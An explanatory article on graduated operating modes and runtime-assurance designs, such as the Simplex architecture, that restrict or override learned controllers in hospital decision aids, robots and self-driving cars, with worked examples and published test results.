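# Graduated operating modes with restricted outputs in AI systems for high-stakes, time-critical decisions

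## What graduated operating modes are

Graduated operating modes are a fixed, ordered set of states for a decision system, in which each state allows fewer or simpler outputs than the one before. The system moves to a more restricted state when the situation grows more dangerous, and back when the danger passes. For example, an airliner's collision-avoidance system stops issuing instructions to descend when the aircraft is near the ground. The idea comes from conventional automation, which is software whose rules people write by hand. Designers have begun to apply it to learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

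In a hypothetical hospital ward, a decision aid built on a learned model ranks every treatment it covers for a routine patient's condition and estimates the benefit of each. If the patient becomes unstable, the aid hides the ranking and shows only the next steps of the hospital's written protocol: giving fluid, taking specified blood samples and calling the resuscitation team. If the incoming data are unreliable, because a sensor has slipped or two laboratory results contradict each other, the aid stops giving advice and only alerts staff to check the patient.

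The design has four parts:

- The *trigger* is the measured quantity whose value causes a change of mode. The aid has two: a severity score computed from pulse, blood pressure and breathing, and a check on the quality of its data.
- The *modes* are the states themselves, in order: routine, protocol, alert-only.
- The *permitted set* is the collection of outputs that a given mode allows.
- The *transition rule* says when the aid enters and leaves each mode.

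A₀, A₁ and A₂ are the sets of outputs permitted in the routine, protocol and alert-only modes. In the simplest design, each set contains the next (A₂ ⊂ A₁ ⊂ A₀). Protocol steps and alerts are then also available in routine mode, so nothing the aid shows in an emergency is new to the staff. A designer may instead include a plain-language alarm only in alert-only mode. A₂ is then still simpler than the other sets, but it is not a subset of them.

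The permitted set limits what the system can output, but not how the system produces it. One version of the aid keeps the learned model running and discards any output outside the set. Another replaces the model with a short hand-written program that supplies the protocol steps. The two screens might look identical, but in the filtering version the recommendation still comes from the model and is subject to the model's errors. The hand-written program can go wrong only where its code, the protocol or the patient data are wrong.

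A single threshold for changing modes can make the aid switch back and forth. Suppose the severity score runs from 0 to 20 and the aid is in protocol mode whenever the score is 7 or higher. If a patient's scores go 6, 7, 6, 7, 6, the screen changes four times in five readings. Designers avoid this with *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. If the aid enters protocol mode at 7 and leaves only at 4 or below, the same readings cause one change. The drawback is that the aid stays restricted for a patient who has settled at 5, perhaps for hours, though a score of 5 on arrival would not have triggered the restriction.

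Any such rule can err in two ways. A *false restriction* means entering a narrower mode when the situation did not call for it. For example, a patient shivers, the pulse reading jumps, and the staff lose the ranking of treatments. A *missed restriction* means staying in a wider mode when the situation called for a narrower one. A young patient who bleeds slowly can hold a normal blood pressure until late, so the aid keeps ranking treatments after the emergency has begun. Lowering the threshold gives fewer missed restrictions but more false ones, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both requires a better trigger.

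Someone or something must also have the authority to change the mode. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this invocation authority. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes how it can rest with the operator, the computer, or both through mutual suggestion and approval. Automation is *adaptable* if the operator changes its level and *adaptive* if the system does. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable automation, since the pilot can adjust it at any time. The hospital aid is adaptive, although its designers could let a nurse switch it to protocol mode by hand before the score reaches 7.

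### Four kinds of trigger

Designers restrict a system's outputs in response to triggers such as danger in the outside world, internal faults, the model's uncertainty and the state of the operator, and the argument for each trigger is different.

*Environmental risk* is danger from the situation outside the system, such as terrain, traffic or a patient's condition. A system that restricts its outputs for this reason may be working perfectly. The argument for restricting them anyway is that when a patient is unstable, for example, a wrong recommendation does more harm and staff have less time to catch it. But good advice is also most valuable then, and most of the disagreement about graduated operating modes is about which effect is larger.

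An *internal fault* is easier to reason about, because few people would want full recommendations from a component they know is broken. Examples include a dead sensor, a crashed process, or a disagreement between two redundant channels. This kind of fault triggers the hospital aid's alert-only mode.

*Model uncertainty* concerns the model's confidence in a particular answer. For example, the model may have no good basis for ranking one drug above another, even though the equipment works and the patient may be stable. A trigger based on model uncertainty depends on the model's estimate of its own reliability. That estimate can also be wrong, so a model that is confident but mistaken stays in its widest mode. One practical advantage of environmental triggers, such as a reading from a blood-pressure cuff, is that they don't depend on the model in this way.

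*Operator state* means fatigue, overload or inattention in the person using the system. Researchers have long studied it in conventional automation. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the origins of adaptive automation and then discusses the classification of "operator functional state", the attempt to infer from measurements how well a person is coping. When the operator has too much to do, the usual remedy is for the machine to take over more of the work, whereas the environmental triggers described above make the machine offer less.

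Graduated operating modes in the strict sense have an environmental trigger, but real systems also use the other kinds, as the hospital aid does. The triggers tend to occur together. An unstable patient moves about and dislodges sensors, the patient's physiology may be unlike most of the model's training data, and the nurse is busy. One emergency can therefore activate all four kinds of trigger, which makes it hard to tell from the record which restriction helped.

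### Two published design patterns

Software engineers write up reusable solutions to recurring problems as *design patterns*. Two published patterns for AI systems come close to graduated operating modes, but neither fully matches them.

Microsoft offers a fallback pattern for AI systems that are too uncertain to act. A *fallback* is the simpler behaviour that a system adopts when its full behaviour is no longer allowed. The designer first finds out how the system performs and how confident it is, then chooses a threshold beyond which failure becomes more likely or more serious for the user. When the system reaches the threshold, it hands the task to a person or to another automated solution, such as an older technology or a simpler version of the same model. Microsoft's references include Katz's back-off model, an old language-modelling method that uses a shorter run of words when a longer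 one has turned up too rarely to support an estimate.

The words "more costly" add environmental risk to a pattern that is otherwise about uncertainty. Microsoft does not develop the point, but a designer who accounts for this risk would have to raise the confidence threshold as the danger increases, since 80% confidence might be ample for a routine patient and too low for an unstable one.

It does give a useful list of ways a fallback can go wrong. The switch can come too late, or the simpler method may be unable to fix the original problem. Frequent switching disrupts the user's work if the user notices it. Three more problems can arise when the system hands over to a person: the signal may be unclear, unnoticeable or late, the person may not know how to take over, or the person may take over without knowing what to do next. Microsoft recommends giving the user enough time to consent or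 react, but time is scarce in a time-critical setting, and changing the on-screen wording can't add more.

The second pattern, the *AI Mode Switcher* from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lets users turn the AI component of a system on and off while the system runs, so the user, rather than the designer, decides when to use AI. Examples include Tesla's driver-assistance features and a Baidu minibus that a staff member can put into manual mode by braking. The pattern's "built-in guard", the closest feature in either pattern to an environmental trigger, lets the AI component start only within predefined conditions such as its domain of use.

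CSIRO acknowledges that performance may suffer in a real-time or near-real-time system if the operator keeps switching the component on and off. Hysteresis prevents this kind of repeated switching when the switching is automatic. The pattern also includes a fallback that returns the system to its state before the AI's decision. This fallback is less suited to emergencies, because a drug in a patient's bloodstream can't be taken back the way a database entry can be reversed.

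Neither pattern amounts to a full set of graduated operating modes. Microsoft's has a trigger and a fallback but no rule for returning to normal. CSIRO's has two states, on and off, and its main trigger is the user's judgement. The patterns show what practitioners consider sound practice, and little more. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes how CSIRO's researchers compiled their collection from 205 academic items and 69 items of grey literature, such as company and government publications, by looking for solutions that other people had proposed or used. That method can show that a pattern exists and has users, but not that it reduces harm. Microsoft likewise says only that its fallback "may increase safety".

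### Levels and stages of automation

In both patterns, the AI component is either present or absent. Human-factors researchers make finer distinctions, starting with how much of a task the machine does.

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and the manipulators and sensors they carry. They introduced a ten-level scale for dividing a job between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and their version is roughly as follows.

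| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lays out every alternative |
| 3 | Cuts the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees |
| 6 | Leaves the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
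| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it sees fit |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

The 2000 paper added a second dimension by dividing this sort of task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. A radar display may automate almost all the gathering and analysis but leave the choice to a controller. In its routine mode, the hospital aid does most of the gathering and analysis and recommends actions, but a nurse gives the drug.

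A system can narrow its output in two ways. It can offer fewer options while giving the same kind of help, as when the aid still recommends treatments but draws them only from the protocol. It can also drop to a lower level of help, from advice to warning, as in the alert-only mode. In that mode the aid no longer helps choose an action, but it keeps a reduced role in the earlier stages, enough to tell the staff that something needs attention.

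The first way fits the ten-level scale poorly. Between levels 2 and 4, a machine that shows fewer alternatives counts as more automated because it has done more of the choosing. An aid that goes from a full list of treatments to a single protocol step therefore moves from level 2 to level 4, even though its designers believe they are restraining it. The scale assumes that the computer did the selecting, but in protocol mode a hospital committee did most of it months earlier, without time pressure. Still, the nurse at the bedside sees one instruction instead of ten choices and may find it harder to refuse.

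The number of outputs a system may give should be considered separately from the share of the decision left to the person, because restricting outputs can increase or reduce that share. Dropping from advice to a bare warning leaves the person more to decide, while cutting a list to one item leaves less. The claim that restricted modes "keep humans in control" therefore holds for the drop to warnings but may well fail for the shortened list.

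### Classifications that stay fixed

The best-known levels today describe products and do not change while the product is running. SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in its document J3016. The April 2021 edition replaced the 2018 edition and kept the six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems* (2021).

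The levels depend on who performs which parts of the "dynamic driving task". ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, describes this task as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, excluding strategic choices such as the destination. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* adds that "role" refers to the role expected from the design, and "not necessarily to the actual performance" of the actor. A car with a level 3 feature is therefore still a level 3 car in thick fog, however well the feature performs there.

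Fog does affect whether the feature may run at all. J3016 calls the specific conditions for which designers built a feature its *operational design domain*. If fog takes a level 3 car outside that domain, the system asks the person in the driving seat to take over. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide to the roles at each level, that person must be receptive to the request and respond in time, and also decides whether and how to reach a "minimal risk condition", the standard's name for a safe state such as a car parked at the roadside. Under this arrangement, a level 3 system has only two modes, doing all of the driving or none of it.

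The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a fixed scheme as well. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation has three levels: assistance to a human, teaming between human and machine, and advanced automation. An applicant assigns a product to one level before approval, and that level determines which assurance requirements apply.

The same habit has carried over to AI agents, systems that plan and act over several steps. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) adopt five levels of autonomy named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They present the scheme as a successor to Sheridan and Verplank, the 2000 paper and J3016. An agent at the first two levels counts towards a low risk tier, and one at the next two counts towards a medium tier. An agent whose user can only observe is automatically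 placed in the high tier. They advise organisations to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, but a sudden emergency in the middle of a task is not one of these changes. The approver level does include a little graduated behaviour, because the agent works alone until it meets a specified risk scenario and then has to ask for approval.

Fixed labels are useful to regulators and buyers, who must decide beforehand how much testing and supervision a product requires. But a nurse in an emergency needs to know what the aid may do at that moment, which a fixed label doesn't show. A system with graduated operating modes would presumably take its label from its least restricted mode, where it can do the most harm, even if it makes all its hardest decisions in more restricted ones.

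### Fail-safe design and the missing safe state

Engineers had words for stepping down long before anyone trained a model on patient data. They developed them for internal faults. The terms overlap in practice, but the main distinctions are these:

- A *fail-safe* system responds to failure by entering a condition that protects people. A train whose control system loses power applies its brakes.
- A *fail-silent* component stops producing output when it detects a fault, so that no other part receives a wrong value.
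- A *fail-operational* system goes on doing its job after a fault, usually because a spare takes over. A building with a backup generator supplies the same voltage at the wall socket when the grid goes down.
- *Graceful degradation* means carrying on at a reduced level. The building without a full-sized generator runs its lights dimmer and its lifts more slowly.

Graduated operating modes most resemble graceful degradation, which also reduces a system's functions in stages, but the cause is different. The lift runs slowly because it has less power, whereas the hospital aid in protocol mode withholds a ranking it could still compute. The designers of a restricted system therefore have to show that the restriction is worth the loss of output that might have been useful.

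Fail-safe design requires a *safe state*, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. The standard example is a stopped train. An aircraft in flight has no safe state because it has to keep flying until it lands. If the autopilot switches itself off, the pilots have to take over, probably at a bad moment. An unstable patient is in much the same position, because the illness continues while the decision aid is off and waiting is itself a choice of treatment.

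In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a study of industrial process control run on conventional software, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the trouble with handing over control to a human operator. Bainbridge argued that automation may expand the problems with the operator that designers meant to eliminate. The usual approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest cases, with little practice in handling the ordinary ones.

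The problem remains with learned models. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to reduce harm. In handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the machine together do better than either alone. Even handover, the least demanding, requires that the person already understands the situation well enough for a safe transfer. The paper also warns against oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A mode that hands the whole task to an unprepared nurse would do this.

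Where no safe state exists, the narrowest mode still has to do something useful. A standard engineering arrangement for this is the Simplex architecture, which keeps a simple, well-understood controller ready to take over from a complex one. In the hospital aid, the protocol steps and alerts serve the same purpose.

It also has silence, which belongs in the permitted set like any other output. Suppose that one patient in ten on the ward is deteriorating at a given time, and that a working alarm catches 90% of those patients and sounds falsely for 20% of the others. When this alarm stays silent, the chance that the patient is deteriorating is

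(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.4%.

Because the alarm has not sounded, the nurse can lower the estimated risk from 10% to under 2%. But if the aid has entered a mode in which this alarm cannot sound, the risk is still 10%. A nurse who doesn't know that the mode has changed will underestimate the risk about sevenfold. These figures are invented, but the effect will occur with any alarm good enough for people to rely on.

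Fail-silent design is not a good model for systems that advise people. Silence works between two machines because a programmer can tell the receiving machine to treat a missing message as a fault. To a person, an empty screen could mean that the aid found nothing wrong, is under restriction, or has crashed. The designer can remove most of the ambiguity by having the aid announce its mode ("recommendations off, sensor data unreliable"), but the announcement takes up attention when the person has little to spare.

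### Three alternatives

Whether graduated operating modes are a good idea depends on what a hospital or an airline would use instead. The three serious alternatives differ most when the patient's score reaches 7.

Under *full-capability operation*, the aid may give any output it can produce, whatever the conditions, and the ranked list stays on the screen. A patient whose illness fits no protocol benefits from everything the model can offer, and there is no trigger to misfire. But staff must find the one relevant line under pressure, and they have no protection from a wrong recommendation that would do little harm at a quiet time but is fatal in an emergency.

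A plain *on/off switch* shuts the aid down at 7. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that researchers traditionally studied automation as a binary choice in which either the human or the machine has the task, and only later discussed intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. A switch has only two states to test and explain, and nobody has to learn what protocol mode means. But it also removes the protocol steps and the alerts, which were the outputs least likely to do harm. If the situation has no safe state, the switch produces the abrupt handover that Bainbridge worried about.

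The last candidate is *full output with uncertainty displayed*. The system still ranks the treatments, and it shows a probability, a range or a mark of low confidence for each one. Similar tools are already familiar in radiology. Gaube and colleagues discuss one that reads head scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and they suggest that communicating uncertainty may be a precondition for effective oversight. Because this mode withholds nothing, it relies on the reader to discount weak advice, which requires accurate probabilities and enough time to read them.

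Even an improved display of uncertainty would still not show how much harm an error could do. A model can be 95% sure of a treatment for an unstable patient, and the screen will correctly show high confidence, but the remaining 5% may now be a risk of death when an hour earlier it was a risk of a rash. If the display shows only uncertainty, staff must judge the stakes themselves. Graduated operating modes build the stakes into the rule in advance, which helps if the designers judged them well and does harm if they did not.

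A fair test of these designs would run each one with the same underlying model on the same cases, including cases where the trigger fires wrongly. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether the modes or a better model caused any improvement.

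## Proofs and engineering designs for switching modes

Engineers can prove that a machine with an untrustworthy controller stays safe if a simpler controller can always take over in time. The proof is for the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers originally used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). More recent designs use a neural network as the untrustworthy controller. The wider family of such designs is called *runtime assurance* because the checks happen while the system runs, not only before its release.

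A Simplex system has three parts:

- The *high-performance controller* does the job well, but nobody has verified it.
- The *safe controller* is simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do. Often it only slows the machine or stops it.
- The *monitor* selects which controller's command reaches the motors.

The parts repeat the same cycle every *control period*, which lasts a few thousandths of a second in a fast machine and perhaps a tenth of a second in a slow one:

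1. Sensors measure the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
2. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts where that command would take the system.
4. If the safe controller could still recover from there, the monitor passes the command on. If not, it sends the safe controller's command instead.
5. Once the safe controller has brought the system well back from danger, the monitor returns control to the high-performance controller.

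Simplex therefore has two graduated operating modes. The wide mode permits any command from which the safe controller could still recover, while the narrow mode permits only the safe controller's own command. The trigger for switching depends on what the safe controller can handle, so a ten-metre gap to a wall may be enough with one set of brakes and too short with another.

### The recoverable region

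The *recoverable region*, R, is the set of states from which the safe controller can still keep the system within its safety limits and bring it back to normal. R depends on the machine and the safe controller but not on the high-performance controller, so nobody has to analyse the high-performance controller's neural network.

A state can be harmless at the moment and still lie outside R. A car three metres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything, but no brakes will save it. The monitor therefore has to look ahead. If F(x, u) is the set of all states that the system could reach from state x by the next check under command u, the switching condition is:

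pass u only if F(x, u) ⊆ R; otherwise use the safe controller.

In words, the monitor must hand over before the next control period could carry the system outside the recoverable region.

Suppose the system starts inside R. If the monitor passes a command, the check guarantees that the next state is also inside R. If the monitor rejects the command, the safe controller takes over and, by the definition of R, keeps the system inside R. The same reasoning applies at every later period, so the system never leaves R. The proof requires no assumption about the high-performance controller, so it holds for any command the machine can carry out, however bad.

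*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, proves a related result for self-driving cars. If the learned planner's proposal breaks a constraint, the safety layer sends that constraint back to the planner, which gets one chance to plan again. If the second proposal also fails, the safety layer applies its own safe action. The final action always satisfies the constraints because it either has passed the check or is safe by assumption. This theorem covers a single decision. To cover a whole journey, the constraints must also require that the next state be recoverable, which is the switching condition again.

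For most real machines nobody can calculate R exactly, so designers compute an estimate that should lie inside it. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. They fitted an ellipsoid inside R and used it to define an index of instability, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimate. An estimate that is too small is safe but makes the monitor switch early, while one that is too large can let the system go past the point of recovery.

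A more exact method divides the possible states into cells and tests each one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, applied it to a wheeled robot that has to stay within one metre of a path. They kept a cell only if a computer proof showed that every course starting in it led back to the path without breaking the limit. The computation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each setting of the safe controller, so it had to happen before the robot set off.

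### A worked example and the timing condition

In an invented example, a delivery vehicle drives towards a wall at 10 m/s (36 km/h). A learned controller sets its speed and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², while the safe controller can only brake. The monitor checks every 0.1 s. The brakes take 0.2 s to engage and then slow the vehicle at 5 m/s².

In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates for the whole interval between two checks. The vehicle then covers three distances before it stops:

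- 1.0 m until the next check, by which time it is travelling at 10.3 m/s
- 10.3 × 0.2 ≈ 2.1 m while the brakes engage
- 10.3² / (2 × 5) ≈ 10.6 m while it brakes.

The total is 13.7 m, so the monitor must hand over at the first check at which the wall is closer than that. If the designer considers only whether the vehicle could stop from its current state, the threshold is 10 × 0.2 + 10² / 10 = 12 m. With the wall 12.5 m away, the monitor lets the learned controller continue. A tenth of a second later the wall is 11.5 m away, the vehicle needs 12.7 m to stop, and it crashes.

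The three distances correspond to detection, switching and recovery. In general, these steps together must take less time than is available before harm occurs, and the designer has to measure the available time with the fallback running. At a constant 10 m/s the vehicle would reach the wall in 1.4 s. Detecting, switching and stopping take about 2.4 s, but the vehicle still stops in time because braking slows its approach.

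Other hazards allow no such extension. Suppose a bleeding patient is ten minutes from irreversible harm. If staff need two minutes to notice, one to switch to the protocol and eight to get blood into the patient, the fallback comes a minute too late, even if the protocol is sound.

### From two modes to several

A system with several modes usually has several triggers, which can select different modes at once. When they do, the system uses the most conservative of those modes. If 0 is normal operation, 1 is degraded operation and 2 is an emergency stop, the system adopts the highest number that any trigger selects. In the hospital aid, a severity score of 8 triggers protocol mode and a slipped sensor triggers alert-only mode. If both happen together, the aid switches to alert-only mode because it is the more conservative of the two.

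If the system always adopts the most restrictive mode that any trigger requires, the order in which triggers fire makes no difference, and no trigger can cancel a restriction that another requires. But each added trigger also adds false restrictions. If three independent triggers each fire wrongly 2% of the time, the system is wrongly restricted almost 6% of the time. The rule also assumes that the most restrictive mode is the safest, which is false if that mode stops a car on a level crossing.

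Nesti and colleagues built a rover whose modes closely follow this graduated pattern. A neural network drives it along a corridor, and a laser scanner measures the distance to walls and obstacles. When nothing is near, the network's commands pass through unchanged. When something is in the outermost of three zones around the rover, the safe controller caps the speed at 1.5 m/s, and in the next zone at 1 m/s. When something is in the innermost zone, the controller stops the rover, and a human operator has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The permitted speeds form nested sets, as in the simplest version of the hospital aid.

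A designer can also add more fallbacks, which leaves the system free more often because only one of them has to work. Adding triggers has the opposite effect, since any one can restrict the system. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two safe controllers: a slower one that could recover from more states, and a faster one that returned to the path sooner. The monitor let the main controller continue as long as either safe controller could still recover. In simulation, the robot strayed slightly farther from the path before the monitor stepped in, an average of 0.44 m, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when each safe controller worked alone.

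#### Preventing chattering

*Chattering* is rapid switching back and forth near a boundary. It makes a machine's motion jerky and wears out its motors. It can also make the machine unstable, because two controllers that are each stable on their own may become unstable when they alternate quickly.

Hysteresis prevents rapid switching back and forth by setting separate thresholds on the system's state for entering and leaving a mode. Nesti and colleagues' system switched to the safe controller when the pendulum's instability index reached 1 and switched back only when the index fell below 0.1. An airliner's collision-avoidance system uses a gap of 100 feet for the same purpose.

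A *minimum dwell time* instead keeps the system in its new mode for at least a set period after a change. This helps when the trigger is so noisy that it jumps across both thresholds. The dwell time must apply only to leaving a restrictive mode, because delaying the move to a safer mode would break the switching condition.

Jäger and colleagues did not use a fixed dwell time. Their robot's monitor hands control back once the robot reaches an inner region where they have proved that even arbitrary switching is stable. They also shrank this region to 90% and 80% of its proven size to add hysteresis, but saw no systematic effect. During a recovery, the monitor may switch to another safe controller only if that controller has a shorter guaranteed recovery time. The number of switches is therefore finite, which prevents chattering between safe controllers.

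Instead of switching outright, a system can use a *safety filter*, which alters each unsafe command by the smallest amount that makes it safe. It can also use a *blending* design, which takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and gives the safe one more weight as danger grows. Jäger and colleagues rejected both for their robot. Filters can chatter near the boundary and may need heavy computation in every period, while blended commands can cancel each other out. Blending suits recommendations even less, because combining half of one drug with half of another doesn't produce a compromise between the two treatments. An advisory system therefore generally has to switch.

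#### Safe regions that change with context

The vehicle in the example needs 13.7 m on a dry road and 24.3 m on a wet road, where its brakes manage only 2.5 m/s². A designer who always uses the wet figure restricts the vehicle needlessly on dry roads, so it makes sense to let the boundary move with road conditions.

For Jäger and colleagues' robot, the relevant context is how sharply the path bends. They divided the range of possible bends into bins and computed a recoverable region for each bin in advance. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which bends the robot could meet before completing a recovery, and accepts only states that are recoverable under all of them. This allows at least as many states as using one region to cover all possible bends, and usually more.

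The monitor depends on its estimate of the context. Averaging over many points of the path could hide a sharp bend and cause missed restrictions, while using only a few points let noise trigger false ones. The team chose the longer average for the physical robot, accepting some risk of missing a bend in return for fewer needless takeovers.

In a racing car, the boundary can move continuously. Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, describe an autonomous racing agent that limits braking and cornering together:

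(|aₓ| / aₓ,max)ᶜ + (|a_y| / a_y,max)ᶜ ≤ 1

Here aₓ and a_y are the car's lengthwise and sideways accelerations, and c sets the shape of the limit. With c = 2 and both maxima at 20 m/s², a car that brakes at 12 m/s² can corner at up to 16 m/s². If rain halves both maxima, the car can no longer brake that hard even in a straight line. The agent adjusts the limit for road friction, tyre temperature and the recent prediction errors of its learned model of the car.

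This agent completed 88.3% of 358 simulated racing scenarios without colliding, leaving the track or losing control. The scenarios were deliberately close to the limit, so the failure rate of nearly 12% doesn't show how often the agent would fail in ordinary driving. The design also lacks a Simplex-style proof, because the agent widens its limit when its learned model predicts that the wider limit is acceptable, and an error in that prediction can result in a limit that is too wide.

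### Tests with learned controllers

According to the proof, a system with a correct model and a working monitor should never break its safety limit. Experiments can test how close real machines come to this and what they lose by switching to the fallback.

In a simple case from Nesti and colleagues, a small neural network kept a pendulum's pole balanced until someone pushed it. The network's response then drove the pole towards falling, so the monitor switched to the conventional controller, which steadied the pole. The monitor later returned control to the network. The slowest exchange between the network and the safety software took 3.98 ms of a 4 ms control period. The team left out the look-ahead step because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was much smaller than the true one. They saw no failures from leaving it out, but without that step the proof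 no longer strictly applies.

The team threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, and the safe controller commanded a stop within the scanner's 100 ms cycle. They then simulated a cyber-attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The speed caps took effect in the bends, and the rover finished its 20-metre course without a collision or a safety stop. The caps had no effect in ordinary driving, because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. These were demonstrations on individual runs, so they do not establish how often the fallback takes over.

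The attack also exposed a weak point in the team's reasoning. They had kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's top speed of 1 m/s, but the attack removed that limit. The side zones therefore depended on the network, which the design was supposed to treat as untrusted.

#### When the machine differs from its model

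Jäger and colleagues provide the most informative test because they tried the same design in an ideal simulation, then in a realistic one, and then on a physical robot. In most trials the main controller was conventional software, and they created faults in it, for example by reversing its steering.

The ideal simulation used the same equations as the proof. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path, just inside its 1 m limit, although the monitor looked ahead by only one 0.05 s control period. The realistic simulation added wheel slip and sensor noise, and the equations described the physical robot even less accurately. The table gives results on circular paths. The takeovers and breaches are totals for the physical robot across all its safe-controller settings and three path curvatures.

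| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Largest deviation, physical robot | Takeovers by the fallback | Breaches of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The physical robot was supposed to stay within one metre of its path, but it strayed more than eleven metres when it used the look-ahead that the proof called for. The mathematics was correct, but the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The team fixed the problem by lengthening the look-ahead through trial and error. This is sensible engineering, but it means the final robot's safety depends on testing as well as proof.

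Half a second of look-ahead was enough to prevent breaches in the realistic simulation but not quite enough on the robot, where three remained. All three happened with both safe controllers in use, and Jäger and colleagues traced them to switches directly to the faster one during a recovery. The second safe controller had given the robot slightly more freedom, but it also added a transition that could go wrong.

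The takeover counts also need careful interpretation. The team injected between five and ten faults for each setting and degree of bend. On the gentlest bend with half a second of look-ahead, the fallback took control 25 to 28 times for each setting, so either single faults caused several takeovers or the monitor intervened when there was no fault.

In the final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human operator drove a route through an urban test track three times, with 0.6 s of look-ahead. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. These counts exclude takeovers at the start and end of the route, which the team attributed to breaks in the path data. The results show that a fallback need not interrupt a competent network very often, though three runs are too few to show that breaches are rare.

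#### The price of a cautious fallback

Bansal and colleagues measured this drawback more directly, in a driving simulator. They compared a learned driving system alone with two versions that had a safety layer. The layer detects obstacles by laser, using a conventional algorithm that is certain to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. In the older version, called Perception Simplex, the layer can respond only with a full stop. In the newer version, the layer also uses the learned system's estimate of the lane markings, so it can brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignore the rest.

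The researchers replayed the learned system's commands from an empty road so that it would not react to a parked obstacle. They ran each system ten times in each of two situations.

| System | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: runs completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
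| Newer version with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The safety layer prevented every collision when the obstacle was in the car's lane. No system collided when the obstacle was in the next lane, but Perception Simplex stopped before finishing nine out of ten runs. Those stops were false restrictions, since there was no collision to prevent. The simulation ended a run whenever the car came to a full stop. A real car could presumably have moved off again, but a sudden stop in traffic carries its own risks.

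Most of the improvement came from the intermediate response. Releasing the throttle is a milder restriction than braking, and it raised the completion rate from 10% to 70% without a collision. This supports using several modes instead of a single drastic one. But the extra mode only helps if the system can tell which situation it is in, and here that information came from the learned component. Even then, the completed runs took over 40% longer than without a safety layer. Whether that delay is justified depends on the expected harm with and without the restriction.

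In a separate simulator, Bansal and colleagues tested the version that reports the broken constraint to the learned planner and lets it plan again. With this feedback, the planner often changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake. This avoided many stops, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

### A monitor worth trusting

The monitor has to be more reliable than the controller it watches and keep working when that controller fails. Nesti and colleagues ran the monitor and a neural network controller on the same chip but in isolated compartments, so that a crash or an intrusion on the network's side could not reach the monitor. Their system also switched modes when the network's output was late.

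Isolation does not help if the monitor has wrong information. Bansal and colleagues assume that all sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car, which excludes crossing pedestrians and oncoming traffic. The guarantee is strict under those assumptions, but many urban accidents violate them.

Their newer version also breaks an old rule by letting the safety layer use a learned output, the lane markings. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection is independent of the obstacle detection that the layer checks. The guarantee covers only cases in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works, and the risk rises when both fail.

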